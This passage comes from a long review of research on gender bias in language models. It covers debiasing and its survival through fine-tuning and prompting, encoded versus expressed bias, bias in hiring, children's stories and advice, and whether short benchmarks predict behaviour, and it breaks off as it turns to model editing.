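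This analysis suggests that the scores were also good because fine-tuning had probably removed much of the model's ability to predict pronouns. For stereotypically male jobs, writing "woman" made the odds of "she" about five times as high in the original GPT-2, but only 12% higher after fine-tuning on Jigsaw. A model that has lost this ability would look unbiased on any test that relies on pronoun predictions.

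Ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of damage. *The Impact of Debiasing on the Performance of Language Models* (Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki, 2023) compared results on test examples that contain female, male or stereotyped words. It found that the usual average scores consistently understate how much debiasing affects performance, because many test sets contain few such words.

### Debiased embeddings in a translation system

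Debiasing can fail even when no training follows it, so relearning can't be the only obstacle. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested three erasure methods on finished systems that translate English into German, Hebrew and Russian. It measured gender accuracy on the 1,584 anti-stereotypical sentences in WinoMT.

A translation system has several tables of vectors, and the best one to edit depended on the debiasing method. The results table gives averages over the three languages. The average before debiasing was 48.1%.

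| Vectors edited | Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection | INLP | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to the part that reads English | 49.6 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Input to the part that writes the translation | 48.0 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Final output | 48.0 | 50.7 | 53.8 |

LEACE made the translations worse at the first position and better at the other two. Erasing gender from the English input can remove the information that the doctor is a woman, which the system needs.

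The results also depended on which words were edited. Translation systems split rare words into pieces, and a piece of "receptionist" may have no gender association of its own. Editing every piece in the vocabulary produced garbled translations. The best results came from editing only the occupations that the system stores whole, which raised accuracy from 57.7% to 61.9% in German, from 45.6% to 48.4% in Hebrew and from 41.0% to 41.2% in Russian. The gains were larger in languages where the system stores more of the occupations whole (83% in German, 65% in Hebrew and 59% in Russian), but three languages are too few to confirm that this explains the difference.

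The exact size of the effect is doubtful, because the best results for each of the three languages average 50.5%, less than the 53.8% reported for LEACE across all three. A manual check also suggests a modest effect. Projection changed 184 of the 1,584 translations, and about 59 of those changes (32%) corrected the occupation's gender.

### Recent evidence from larger models

Experiments since 2025 have found both outcomes. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) reports that for every fairness rule its researchers imposed on an upstream model, at every strength they tried, some way of fine-tuning the model could undo the effect. This does not show that fine-tuning usually does so. The upstream choice still changed which trade-offs between criteria were available to the downstream developer.

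One response is to debias the system while training it on the task. *Bridging the Fairness Gap* (2025) describes two such methods, Causal-Debias and Gender-tuning, as ways to stop bias from re-emerging in applications. These methods lack the main attraction of upstream debiasing, because every developer has to repeat the work for each task.

The best recent evidence in favour of upstream debiasing comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They asked Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers, and trained the models with a four-part loss:

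L = −λ₁ L_unlearn + λ₂ L_learn + λ₃ L_gap + λ₄ L_norm

The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less probable and the other answer more probable. By themselves, they could reverse the bias. L_gap prevents this because it is the squared difference between the two probabilities, which is lowest when they are equal. L_norm keeps the model's behaviour on neutral text close to the original.

The researchers then used the models to classify people in three datasets on credit, employment and income, either by fine-tuning them or by feeding their vectors to another classifier. They chose the most accurate version of each classifier without considering fairness. In most settings, the debiased models led to fairer decisions with no significant loss of accuracy, and adding gender-swapped task data or correcting the outputs helped further.

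This is a direct test of the bias transfer hypothesis on much larger models than RoBERTa, and it contradicts the view that upstream debiasing is futile. But the conditions favoured debiasing, because the training questions and the decisions were both about money and work, and the records were tables of facts about each person, which offer fewer hidden clues to gender than a biography does.

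## What prompting and alignment training leave in place

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can overwrite associations from pretraining or add new ones. Prompting changes only the text the model reads, so the model keeps whatever it learned about gender and jobs, although the prompt affects how much that influences its answer.

Suppose an association in a model's weights triples the odds that "she" refers to the nurse and cuts the odds for "he" to a third. With no other evidence, the model picks the nurse 75% of the time for "she" and 25% for "he", a gap of 50 percentage points. If the grammar favours the nurse by 30 to 1, the odds become 90 to 1 for "she" and 10 to 1 for "he", so the model picks the nurse 98.9% and 90.9% of the time. The gap shrinks to 8 points, although the association hasn't changed.

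### Bias before and after a prompt

Researchers at Apple tested whether bias carries over to prompted models in Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, and later in the longer *Bias after Prompting*. They used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. For each WinoBias sentence, they compared the probabilities the model gave the two occupations when continuing the text, then turned the sentence into a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as options.

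An occupation's selection bias is how often the model picks it when the pronoun is male minus how often it picks it when the pronoun is female. The table gives the average size of this difference over 40 occupations, in percentage points. The correlations compare the occupations' scores before and after prompting.

| | No prompt | Question only | Question with three examples | Correlations with no prompt |
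|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 | 0.98 and 0.97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 0.94 and 0.94 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 0.97 and 0.95 |

Both correlations for Mistral were 0.98, meaning the same occupations leaned male or female with and without a prompt. The researchers call this bias transfer. Prompting more than halved the size of the bias in Llama 3 70B, but the correlation was still 0.94. The results for Llama 3 8B were much like the invented example. With the question-only prompt, its bias fell from 27.7 points to 7.3 in sentences where grammar alone determines who the pronoun refers to, but rose slightly in the others, from 46.0 to 48.7.

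High correlations are less surprising here than in the fine-tuning studies. The measurements before and after prompting use the same weights, sentences and score, so the correlation would be low only if the prompt drastically changed the model's behaviour. The researchers claim only a correlation. Still, the result rules out one interpretation of the fine-tuning studies, that bias in a pretrained model hardly matters to people who adapt it.

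Instructions changed the size of the bias more than its pattern. When Mackraz and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to promote gender equality, its average bias score fell from 27.8 to 25.8, and when they told it to embrace misogyny, the score rose to 32.8. In both cases, the correlation with the unprompted scores was at least 0.96. In *Bias after Prompting*, adding up to 100 worked examples lowered the average to 15.1 at best, with correlations of 0.90 or more. Asking the question first with neutral placeholders reduced Llama 3 8B's bias to 5.7 and the correlation to 0.69, but the correlation stayed at 0.88 or above in the other three models.

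Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, compared prompting and fine-tuning in eight very small models (61 to 256 million parameters). They correlated the models' scores on three intrinsic tests with their scores on three task tests. The nine correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.25 when they fine-tuned the models for the tasks, and from 0.29 to 0.44 when they put 16 examples in the prompt instead. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so no single result is convincing. Prompting gave the higher correlation in all nine comparisons, which is stronger evidence, but the comparisons aren't independent because they use the same models.

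The researchers also debiased the models by fine-tuning and by prompting, matching the methods for how much bias they removed. Fine-tuning on gender-swapped text, or with a projection method, damaged performance more than putting an instruction or examples in the prompt. The final vectors of the fine-tuned models had a similarity of 0.51 to 0.66 with the originals, compared with 0.73 to 0.87 for the prompted models. Prompting does less damage because it leaves the model closer to its original state, which includes the bias.

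### Direct and indirect tests of aligned models

Alignment training changes the weights, so it could in principle remove an association, but in *Bias after Prompting*, instruction tuning removed little of the bias. Before any prompt, average selection bias was 40.9 in the pretrained Mistral and 34.1 in the tuned version, and the occupations' scores in the two versions correlated at 0.99. For Falcon, the averages were 30.9 and 29.5, and the correlation was 0.98.

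Aligned models nonetheless do well on many direct tests. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found that GPT-4 correctly answered "not enough info" to 98% of the BBQ questions that lacked the necessary information. They then gave GPT-4 and seven other aligned models an indirect test modelled on the Implicit Association Test. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two names or nouns after each, such as "girl" or "boy". For school subjects, the score is

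bias = (share of the "girl" subjects that are humanities) + (share of the "boy" subjects that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a complete split. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them in the arts and humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them in the sciences. That reply scores 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. All eight models associated science with boys. Across race, gender, religion and health, the models as a group showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

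Part of the contrast probably comes from the answers each test allows. A model can pass an ambiguous BBQ question by declining to guess, and alignment training teaches models to decline. Every item in the word test calls for a choice, and the models never refused to make one.

Bai and colleagues also tested for bias in decisions. In one test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a couple, Julia and Ben, and then suggested which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which one on management. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.7 times as high, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But GPT-4 completed both tasks in response to a single prompt, and the decisions closely mirrored the word lists, so the link is likely to be weaker in ordinary use. GPT-4 was also less biased when it judged one person at a time instead of comparing two.

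*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a study of race, suggests that alignment can even strengthen such associations. It compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment training. When asked directly whether it agreed with statements linking "black" to guilt, weapons or negative traits, the model gave biased answers 49.6% of the time before the training and 8.1% after. But when asked to pair the words itself, it linked "black" to the negative words 64.1% of the time before and 91.4% after, where 50% would be neutral.

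The researchers suggest that the aligned model reads "black" and "white" as colours when the context is ambiguous, so nothing activates its training against racism. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, they replaced the internal vectors for the two words with vectors from a text plainly about race, and biased pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. When they replaced the colour words with names typical of Black and white Americans, the aligned 70B model made biased pairings only 38.5% of the time.

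The group names make the main result harder to interpret. If the model reads "black" as a colour, pairing it with "terrible" may reflect phrases such as "a black day" more than beliefs about people. "Woman" has no comparable second meaning, so this mechanism may have no close counterpart in gender bias. The experiment still shows that making a model less aware of a group can leave its outputs more biased.

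Tests that treat gender as male or female miss some harms to gender minorities. *The Root Shapes the Fruit* examined 12 models trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers and found harms of this kind that existing benchmarks do not detect.

### What the model encodes and what it writes

*Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts to measure bias inside models and in their output. It tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Each prompt described a person without stating their gender, as in "My friend is a nurse" or "Someone I know loves boxing". The prompts covered professions and sports, which carry gender stereotypes, with months, languages, diseases and colours as controls.

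To measure expressed bias, the researchers had the model continue the prompts for each job 60 times. A larger model labelled the person in each continuation as female, male or neutral, and the job's score was

bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

A job with 6 female, 48 male and 6 neutral continuations would score −0.70. Polarisation is roughly the average distance between the jobs' scores and their mean. It is 0 for a model that writes only male continuations, because every job then gets the same score.

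They measured encoded bias by projecting the model's vector at the end of the same prompt onto a gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues had done this with single words, but here each layer had its own direction. Llama tended to give women the jobs whose vectors leaned female. The correlation was high from the earliest layers onwards for the jobs, but near zero for the diseases.

Bouchouchi and colleagues contrast this with the weak correlations in earlier research, but both findings can be true because the studies tested different things. The earlier studies tested whether a model or embedding with a higher internal bias score leads to a more biased application. Bouchouchi and colleagues tested whether, inside one model, the jobs that lean female internally also lean female in the text.

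They also tested whether the model uses the encoded information. Erasing the gender direction from every vector while Llama generated text reduced polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08. This drop is much stronger evidence that the model uses the information than a correlation would be, at least for short continuations like these.

The "alignment" in the title is extra fine-tuning against gender bias, on more than 12,000 examples adapted from GenderAlign, WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and BBQ. It worked well on expressed bias, moving Llama's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17, and general ability hardly changed. Mistral improved less.

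Inside Llama, the differences between jobs shrank but remained larger than differences along random directions. After training, the internal scores correlated with the bias the model had expressed before training about as well as the original scores had. This was a rank correlation, so it shows that the order of the jobs survived, but not that the associations kept their strength. Some prompts brought the expressed bias back, and erasing the gender direction then cut polarisation from 0.39 to 0.11.

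The training method, LoRA, learns a compact update to the weights instead of adjusting each one freely. More extensive training might remove more of the association, so the experiment does not establish the most that alignment can remove.

The researchers then tested Llama on two more realistic tasks. The extra training reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08 in short reading texts for people learning English, but it did not reduce the bias in bedtime stories about the same professions.

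The way the score treats neutral texts may explain some of this. It counts a model that avoids gender altogether as unbiased, and after training, Llama continued "Someone I know is a secretary" with "they". Avoiding gender is easy in one sentence but harder in a bedtime story, where the nurse soon has a name and a pronoun. Bouchouchi and colleagues did not test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a developer who checked only the short continuations would have wrongly expected fairer stories.

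Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) also found that encoded and expressed stereotypes are correlated. The correlation was stronger in the chat version of LLaMA-2 (0.55) than in its base version or in BERT.

### When a model writes the opposite of what it encodes

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four image-reading models on pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost never mentioned gender. But when asked to guess "male" or "female", all four mostly answered "male", even for many jobs that women dominate. Make-up artist was the only occupation they consistently guessed to be female. Women are 92% of US hairdressers, but the models guessed "male" for 88% to 97% of the hairdresser pictures.

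The researchers compared the vectors for small patches of each picture with the vectors for words such as "father" and "mother" to see what the models encoded. For babysitters, the patches were closer to the female words, although the models answered "male". Male associations strengthened across the layers up to the output, while female ones peaked partway through and then weakened. The final guess was therefore more male than the encoded association, so inferring stereotypes from the internal vectors would have predicted the wrong answer.

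An image generator produced the pictures, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender, but some cues remained. Changing the clothing from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association, so part of the male default may come from the clothing the generator gave the workers. The researchers credit alignment for the neutral descriptions, but all four models were instruction-tuned, so confirming this would require a comparison with untuned versions.

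### Reasoning step by step

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and users can prompt other models to do so by asking them to "think step by step". This reasoning can help a model avoid a stereotype that the question invites, but it can also steer the model toward a stereotyped answer.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, tested step-by-step prompting on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer was always that the text doesn't give enough information. The table shows how often five open models gave this answer without and with the prompting.

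| | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% → 76% | 22% → 31% | 32% → 40% | 46% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% → 95% | 65% → 79% | 60% → 60% | 69% → 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98% → 97% | 95% → 93% | 82% → 75% | 71% → 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 100% → 100% | 97% → 93% | 78% → 69% | 92% → 90% |
| QwQ | 97% → 99% | 85% → 68% | 64% → 64% | 78% → 77% |

Step-by-step prompting mostly helped the two models that had guessed most often. It did little for the Qwen models or QwQ, a model trained specifically to reason, and sometimes made them guess more. The models' reasoning was about equally coherent whether the final answer was biased or not, and some logically sound reasoning still ended in a stereotype.

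Pearman and colleagues also trained probes on the models' internal vectors and conclude that gender bias remains embedded there. The probes predicted whether the model would pick the stereotyped answer, its opposite or "unknown". High accuracy shows that the coming answer can be read from the vectors. The same would be true of many multiple-choice questions, so this is weak evidence of a lasting association between gender and other concepts.

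Results were more encouraging for larger commercial models. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' word test on 15 stereotypes. Switching on reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4.1's average score from 0.59 to 0.18. OpenAI's o3, which reasons by default, scored 0.13, compared with 0.41 for GPT-4.1, which doesn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.52 and 0.49) and Llama 3.3 (0.46 both times) hardly changed. The association between gender and career was among those that fell most.

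The large drop in Claude is more informative than the one between GPT-4.1 and o3, because those are two different models. Apsel and Jones also tested neutral words that usually appear near positive or negative ones, such as "restore" and "cause". Reasoning did not weaken those associations in any model, so it seems to draw on what a model has learned about stereotypes rather than suppress word associations in general. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that the reasoning models may do better on this test and still be biased elsewhere.

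### When encoded gender does harm

A model can still encode gender in its vectors without being harmful. Some tasks, such as translation, require gender information, and a model needs some association between nurses and women to answer a question about who works in nursing. Bai and colleagues do not necessarily want a model with no measurable associations, since it might be unable to recognise a stereotype. The race experiment supports the same conclusion.

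Encoded information also has to change a model's output before it can affect anyone. *It's How You Ask* (2026) found that signing prompts with names associated with women or men had virtually no effect on the complexity or style of the answers, but writing the prompts in a style associated with women or men did change the answers. An audit that tested only names would have missed this difference, and one that found gender in the model's vectors would not have shown which cue changed the answers.

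The erasure experiment by Bouchouchi and colleagues is a better test because it removes gender information and checks whether the output changes. However, each result applies to only one task. The experiment shows that Llama uses gender associations when it invents a nurse, but not whether it would do so when ranking nurses for a job.

Associations that no current task uses can still cause bias later. When Orgad and colleagues gave their apparently debiased biography classifiers a new final layer, much of the bias came back. These leftover associations should matter more to the maker of a general model, who can't test every use in advance, than to someone building a single, fixed application, who can test what it does and largely ignore its vectors.

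## What current models do in hiring, writing and advice

A developer can test what a model does in one application, but the result may not hold in another. Studies published in 2026 found some models that prefer women when choosing whom to interview, some that usually make animal characters male when they give them a gender, and some that blame men more than women for the same behaviour. Some of the models were already old when the studies appeared, so the findings may not apply to newer ones.

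### Job applications

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave seven models 120 real CVs from 24 industries. They changed only the name, or added "(she/her)", "(he/him)" or "(they/them)" to a gender-neutral name. In separate prompts, they asked how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what pay to offer. The paper was published in April 2026 but is based on a 2024 thesis, and its models include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemini 1.0.

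Overall, the models were 14.46% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, and most rated women as more qualified. But the bias changed direction on pay, with five of the seven models (all except GPT-4 and Gemini) offering women less on average. Across all industries, the pay gap was small, at under 3 cents on the dollar. The largest gap, 89 cents for a woman per dollar for a man, came from one model (Mistral) in one industry (consulting) with one version of the prompt.

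Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested newer models in June 2026. They matched invented candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and asked 13 models to answer "yes" or "no" to giving each candidate a phone interview. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of candidates who were identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's.

GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, gave men a yes 1.92 percentage points more often than women. Ten of the other twelve models favoured women, by between 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) and 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku). Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 still gave both candidates the same answer in about 95% of pairs. But a small preference can matter when one program screens applicants for many employers.

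GPT-3.5's preference for men did not appear in every test, and results from one model can't show how all models behaved in 2023. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark, JobFair, which used real CVs in healthcare, finance and construction and found GPT-3.5 biased against men in all three. It also cites a test of 22 models on 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. The preference for women is therefore common, but the same model can favour men or women depending on the CVs, the jobs and the question.

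### The same candidate in four languages

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, asked six models to imagine they had just hired someone and to rate that person on a 100-item personality questionnaire. The prompt described the person only by sex. The researchers repeated this 400 times for each sex in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese.

The table gives results for emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. Each figure is Cohen's d, the women's average minus the men's, divided by the standard deviation. The first row comes from people who rated themselves on the same items, with data from Hong Kong used in place of mainland China.

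| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the US, Korea, Japan and Hong Kong | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

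DeepSeek roughly matched the human difference between the sexes in Japanese but showed almost no difference in Chinese. Claude's difference was one and a half times the human one in English and five times the human one in Korean. The Korean ratio is higher mostly because the human difference is smaller in Korea, since Claude's own difference was only about a third larger than in English.

Choi and colleagues write that the same model can agree with people in English and exaggerate in Korean. No model did this by their own criterion, which is whether the human figure falls inside the model's 95% confidence interval. Gemini came closest, with a figure somewhat below the human one in English and about one and a half times the human one in Korean.

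The comparison with people is also imprecise. The human scores are self-descriptions, while the models' scores are guesses about a stranger. The standard deviation for people measures how much individuals differ, and the one for a model measures how much its answers vary when it repeats the task. If women score 0.3 points higher on average, d is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.6 but 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A model with very consistent answers can therefore appear to exaggerate a difference even when it gets the number of points right. The differences between languages are still large enough that an audit in English is weak evidence of how a model will describe candidates in Korean.

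### Animal characters in children's stories

*Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) had six models continue a story that began "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.'" The researchers varied the animal, the place and the sampling temperature, collected 23,800 continuations of up to three sentences, and recorded the pronouns used for the animal. An earlier survey had given 1,327 people nearly the same task. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out animals without a gender.

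| | No gender | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| People | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |

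On average, 2.2% of the animals in the models' stories were female, about a sixth of the share in people's stories. But people wrote only about the river, and in the models' river stories the share was 2.8%, closer to a fifth of the human one. The human sample was also unrepresentative, because it consisted of volunteers recruited through a data journalism site.

In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that AI companies use neutral wording to avoid gender bias and have erased female characters as a result. The table only partly supports this. OLMo 3 was the most neutral model, yet when it gave animals a gender, they were female almost as often as in stories written by people. GPT-5.1 was the least neutral and had one of the strongest male skews. Neutral wording reduces the number of female characters, but it can't explain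 why the characters who do have a gender are so often male.

OLMo 3 chose "he" over "she" for animals by more than three to one, yet Gadhia and colleagues found that it made workers female more often after alignment training. They had explicitly asked for a gender, which may explain some of the contrast.

Longer stories show a weaker male skew. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 148,082 short children's stories from five models, counting gendered names and other gendered words. When the prompt specified no character traits, about 72% of the gendered words in GPT-4o's stories were male. Asking for a stereotypically feminine trait reduced the male share to about 61%, and asking for a stereotypically masculine one raised it to about 76%. Four of the five models leaned male by default. The smallest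 model, which also wrote the worst stories, leaned slightly female.

### Replies to different styles of request

In *It's How You Ask*, the only information the models had about anyone's gender was the style of the request. Researchers at Johns Hopkins took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two ways. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". The other was more direct and used "I". The researchers sent both versions to GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral 7B and a small Llama model.

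For emails and job applications, prompts in the style associated with women generally got replies with shorter words and a lower reading level. GPT-4's replies to these prompts were also less formal, though no less polite or confident. The results for resignation letters were weak because there were only 27 of them. The main comparison gives the direction and statistical significance of each difference but not its size, so it is hard to tell whether a colleague would notice. An email that is easier to read is also not necessarily worse. In a preliminary test reported in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work* (Dunham, 2026), an AI judge usually found the replies to the direct style more authoritative and competent.

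To test whether models simply copy the style of the request, the researchers predicted the complexity of each reply from the same measure of the request. The request's complexity explained at most 34% of the variation, and usually much less. Other differences between the requests could still affect the replies. In the researchers' example, the model began its reply to "Let's compose an email together" with "I'd be happy to help you" and some chat about the draft, but went straight to the email when told "Compose an email". The first request asks for collaboration, and the chat around the draft may account for some of the simpler language.

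The two rewritten versions also differ far more than typical requests from women and men. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) cites a comparison of job interviews in which women used 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words and men 20.32, a difference of about 9%. The experiment shows that style affects the reply for anyone who writes that way, but the average effect on women as a group is probably much smaller than the gap between the replies to the two versions.

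### Advice to people who behaved badly

*Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced GAMA-Bench, a set of 1,298 conflicts described by the person at fault. In one, the narrator has spent money that a couple had set aside for their bees' winter food, and asks whether this was reasonable. Each conflict has a version that begins "I am a man" and one that begins "I am a woman". Ten models answered both, and Gemini 3 Pro scored the answers for blame, empathy and tone.

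The table shows how often five of the models put the full blame on the narrator.

| | Partner conflicts: men | Partner conflicts: women | Public conflicts: men | Public conflicts: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2% | 67.9% | 78.2% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.9% | 66.6% | 61.4% | 51.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 85.2% | 61.0% | 71.4% | 66.1% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 76.7% | 39.3% | 70.9% | 68.2% |
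| Kimi 2.5 | 95.7% | 88.2% | 84.3% | 82.5% |

Across all ten models, men received full blame about 23 percentage points more often in conflicts with a partner and 6 points more often in public ones. In the partner conflicts, answers to men also contained 3.3 more punitive words on average. The gaps narrowed as the behaviour became more serious.

The result does not depend on Gemini scoring its own answers along with the other models'. With GPT-5.4 as the judge instead, the differences went in the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons. Three people who could not see the narrator's gender compared 200 pairs of answers, and their majority view matched the automatic scores 76% to 83% of the time.

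It is less certain that the models were reacting to the narrator's gender. In the partner conflicts, a male narrator has a girlfriend and a female narrator has a boyfriend, so the wronged person's gender changes too. The models may be harsher on men, more protective of women, or both. The public conflicts change only the narrator's gender, and the gap is much smaller in those.

According to Popular AI's *AI judges men more harshly. Can you trust its relationship advice?* (2026), an October 2026 preprint separated the effect of the narrator's gender from that of the other person's gender in 11,270 Reddit disputes. Across four models, the odds of blaming the narrator were between 9% and 52% lower when the narrator was a woman, and 2.7 to 9.2 times as high when the other person was a woman. If the chance of blame started at 50%, a female narrator would lower it to between 32% and 48%, while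 a woman on the other side would raise it to between 73% and 90%. Much of the gap in the partner conflicts could therefore come from the other person's gender.

### Do short tests predict this behaviour?

It would save a lot of work if a standard benchmark could identify the models that will be biased in such tasks. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested this with three scores:

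- stereotype: how much more probable the stereotypical gender is than the other one
- neutrality: the average size of the difference between male and female, in either direction
- skew: the average of male minus female, so that opposite biases cancel

For example, a model that makes 90% of nurses female and 90% of surgeons male has a neutrality score of 0.8 but a skew of 0.

They calculated the stereotype score from WinoBias sentences and the other two from the next word after phrases such as "accountant is". They call these "trick tests" because nobody uses a model that way. They then calculated all three scores for bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. The texts covered 40 occupations, with 30 or 64 texts for each. They left out texts without gendered pronouns.

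The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 was the least biased of three sizes on every short test. It was the least biased in only two of the nine combinations of score and realistic task, while a size picked at random would be the least biased in three on average. Results for four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM were similar. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a developer who tested with bedtime stories instead of the short tests could not have trusted those results for reading exercises.

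The sample is only seven models from two families, all of them now old. Lum and colleagues also wrote their own prompts instead of taking them from real users. Random variation between texts is unlikely to fully explain the results, because with 1,200 texts per task the standard error of Llama's skew score is at most about 0.03.

Mackraz and colleagues found high correlations before and after prompting, but they compared occupations within one model on the same sentences. Lum and colleagues compared models and changed the whole task, so the two results do not contradict each other.

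The older benchmarks would not detect some of the behaviour in the 2026 studies. WinoBias, for example, measures whether a model links "she" to stereotyped jobs such as secretary, so a model could give every woman a slightly better chance of an interview without any change in its score.

### Is the preference for women an overcorrection?

Models are overcorrected if training intended to remove a bias against women has pushed them past equal treatment. Gerszberg and colleagues suggest that the models they tested may have been overcompensating, and one of their results is consistent with this. When pronouns indicated gender, hiring decisions differed significantly by gender in three of the seven models under the plain prompt and in six after the researchers added a sentence about diversity, equity and inclusion, so the added sentence seems to have made the decisions depend more on gender.

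Gao and colleagues also think alignment best explains the preference. They point out that it changed direction after 2023, and that models which favoured women tended to favour Black applicants too. However, GPT-3.5 had also been through alignment training, and the newer models differ from it in pretraining data, size and design. The link with race is also inconsistent, since Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B favoured women without a significant racial gap.

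Comparing versions of one model before and after alignment is a better test. Gadhia and colleagues did this for stories about workers and found a clear shift towards women. Si and colleagues compared versions of the open model Qwen3 and found that post-training often increased the harsher wording towards men. So alignment training probably contributes. But OLMo 3 already overrepresented women in most occupations before alignment, so some of the preference can come from pretraining.

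The results on advice may reflect an old stereotype more than an attempt to be fair. If a model treats men as responsible for what they do and women as emotional or in need of protection, it will blame men more and comfort women more. This helps a woman who asks for advice, but it also means the model takes her less seriously as someone responsible for her actions. The stereotype fits well with the larger effect of a female opponent in the Reddit disputes, but it does not obviously explain why a model would select more women for interviews.

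The design of a test also affects its results. People rarely begin a request for advice with "I am a man", and doing so draws attention to gender. In hiring tests, a name can affect the answer more when the prompt contains little besides a job title and a short profile than when it includes a long CV and a detailed job description. The conflicting results for GPT-3.5 are a reason not to treat any one of these gaps as a fixed property of a model.

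Overcorrection is most plausible as an explanation for the hiring results, where the preference for women appears across many models and several test designs. None of these studies ran the paired applications on one model before and after each stage of alignment training, which would test the explanation directly. Overcorrection fails as a general account of current models, because models given the same kind of training still almost never make bears, dogs or rabbits female in their writing.

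## Editing a model's weights or activations to patch bias for all tasks

A model that favours women in one task and men in another would need a separate repair for each. Model editing might fix both at once. It changes a small part of a trained model's weights to alter one behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Researchers developed it to correct facts, for example to make a model name Kirill Petrenko instead of Simon Rattle as conductor of the Berlin Philharmonic. To reduce bias, researchers propose to find where a model computes a stereotype and change only that part, so that every task built on the model benefits.

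Editing a model's weights or activations can patch gender bias for all tasks only if the model computes the stereotype in a limited number of places and uses those same places when it writes a story, translates a sentence or ranks applicants.

### Finding the place to edit

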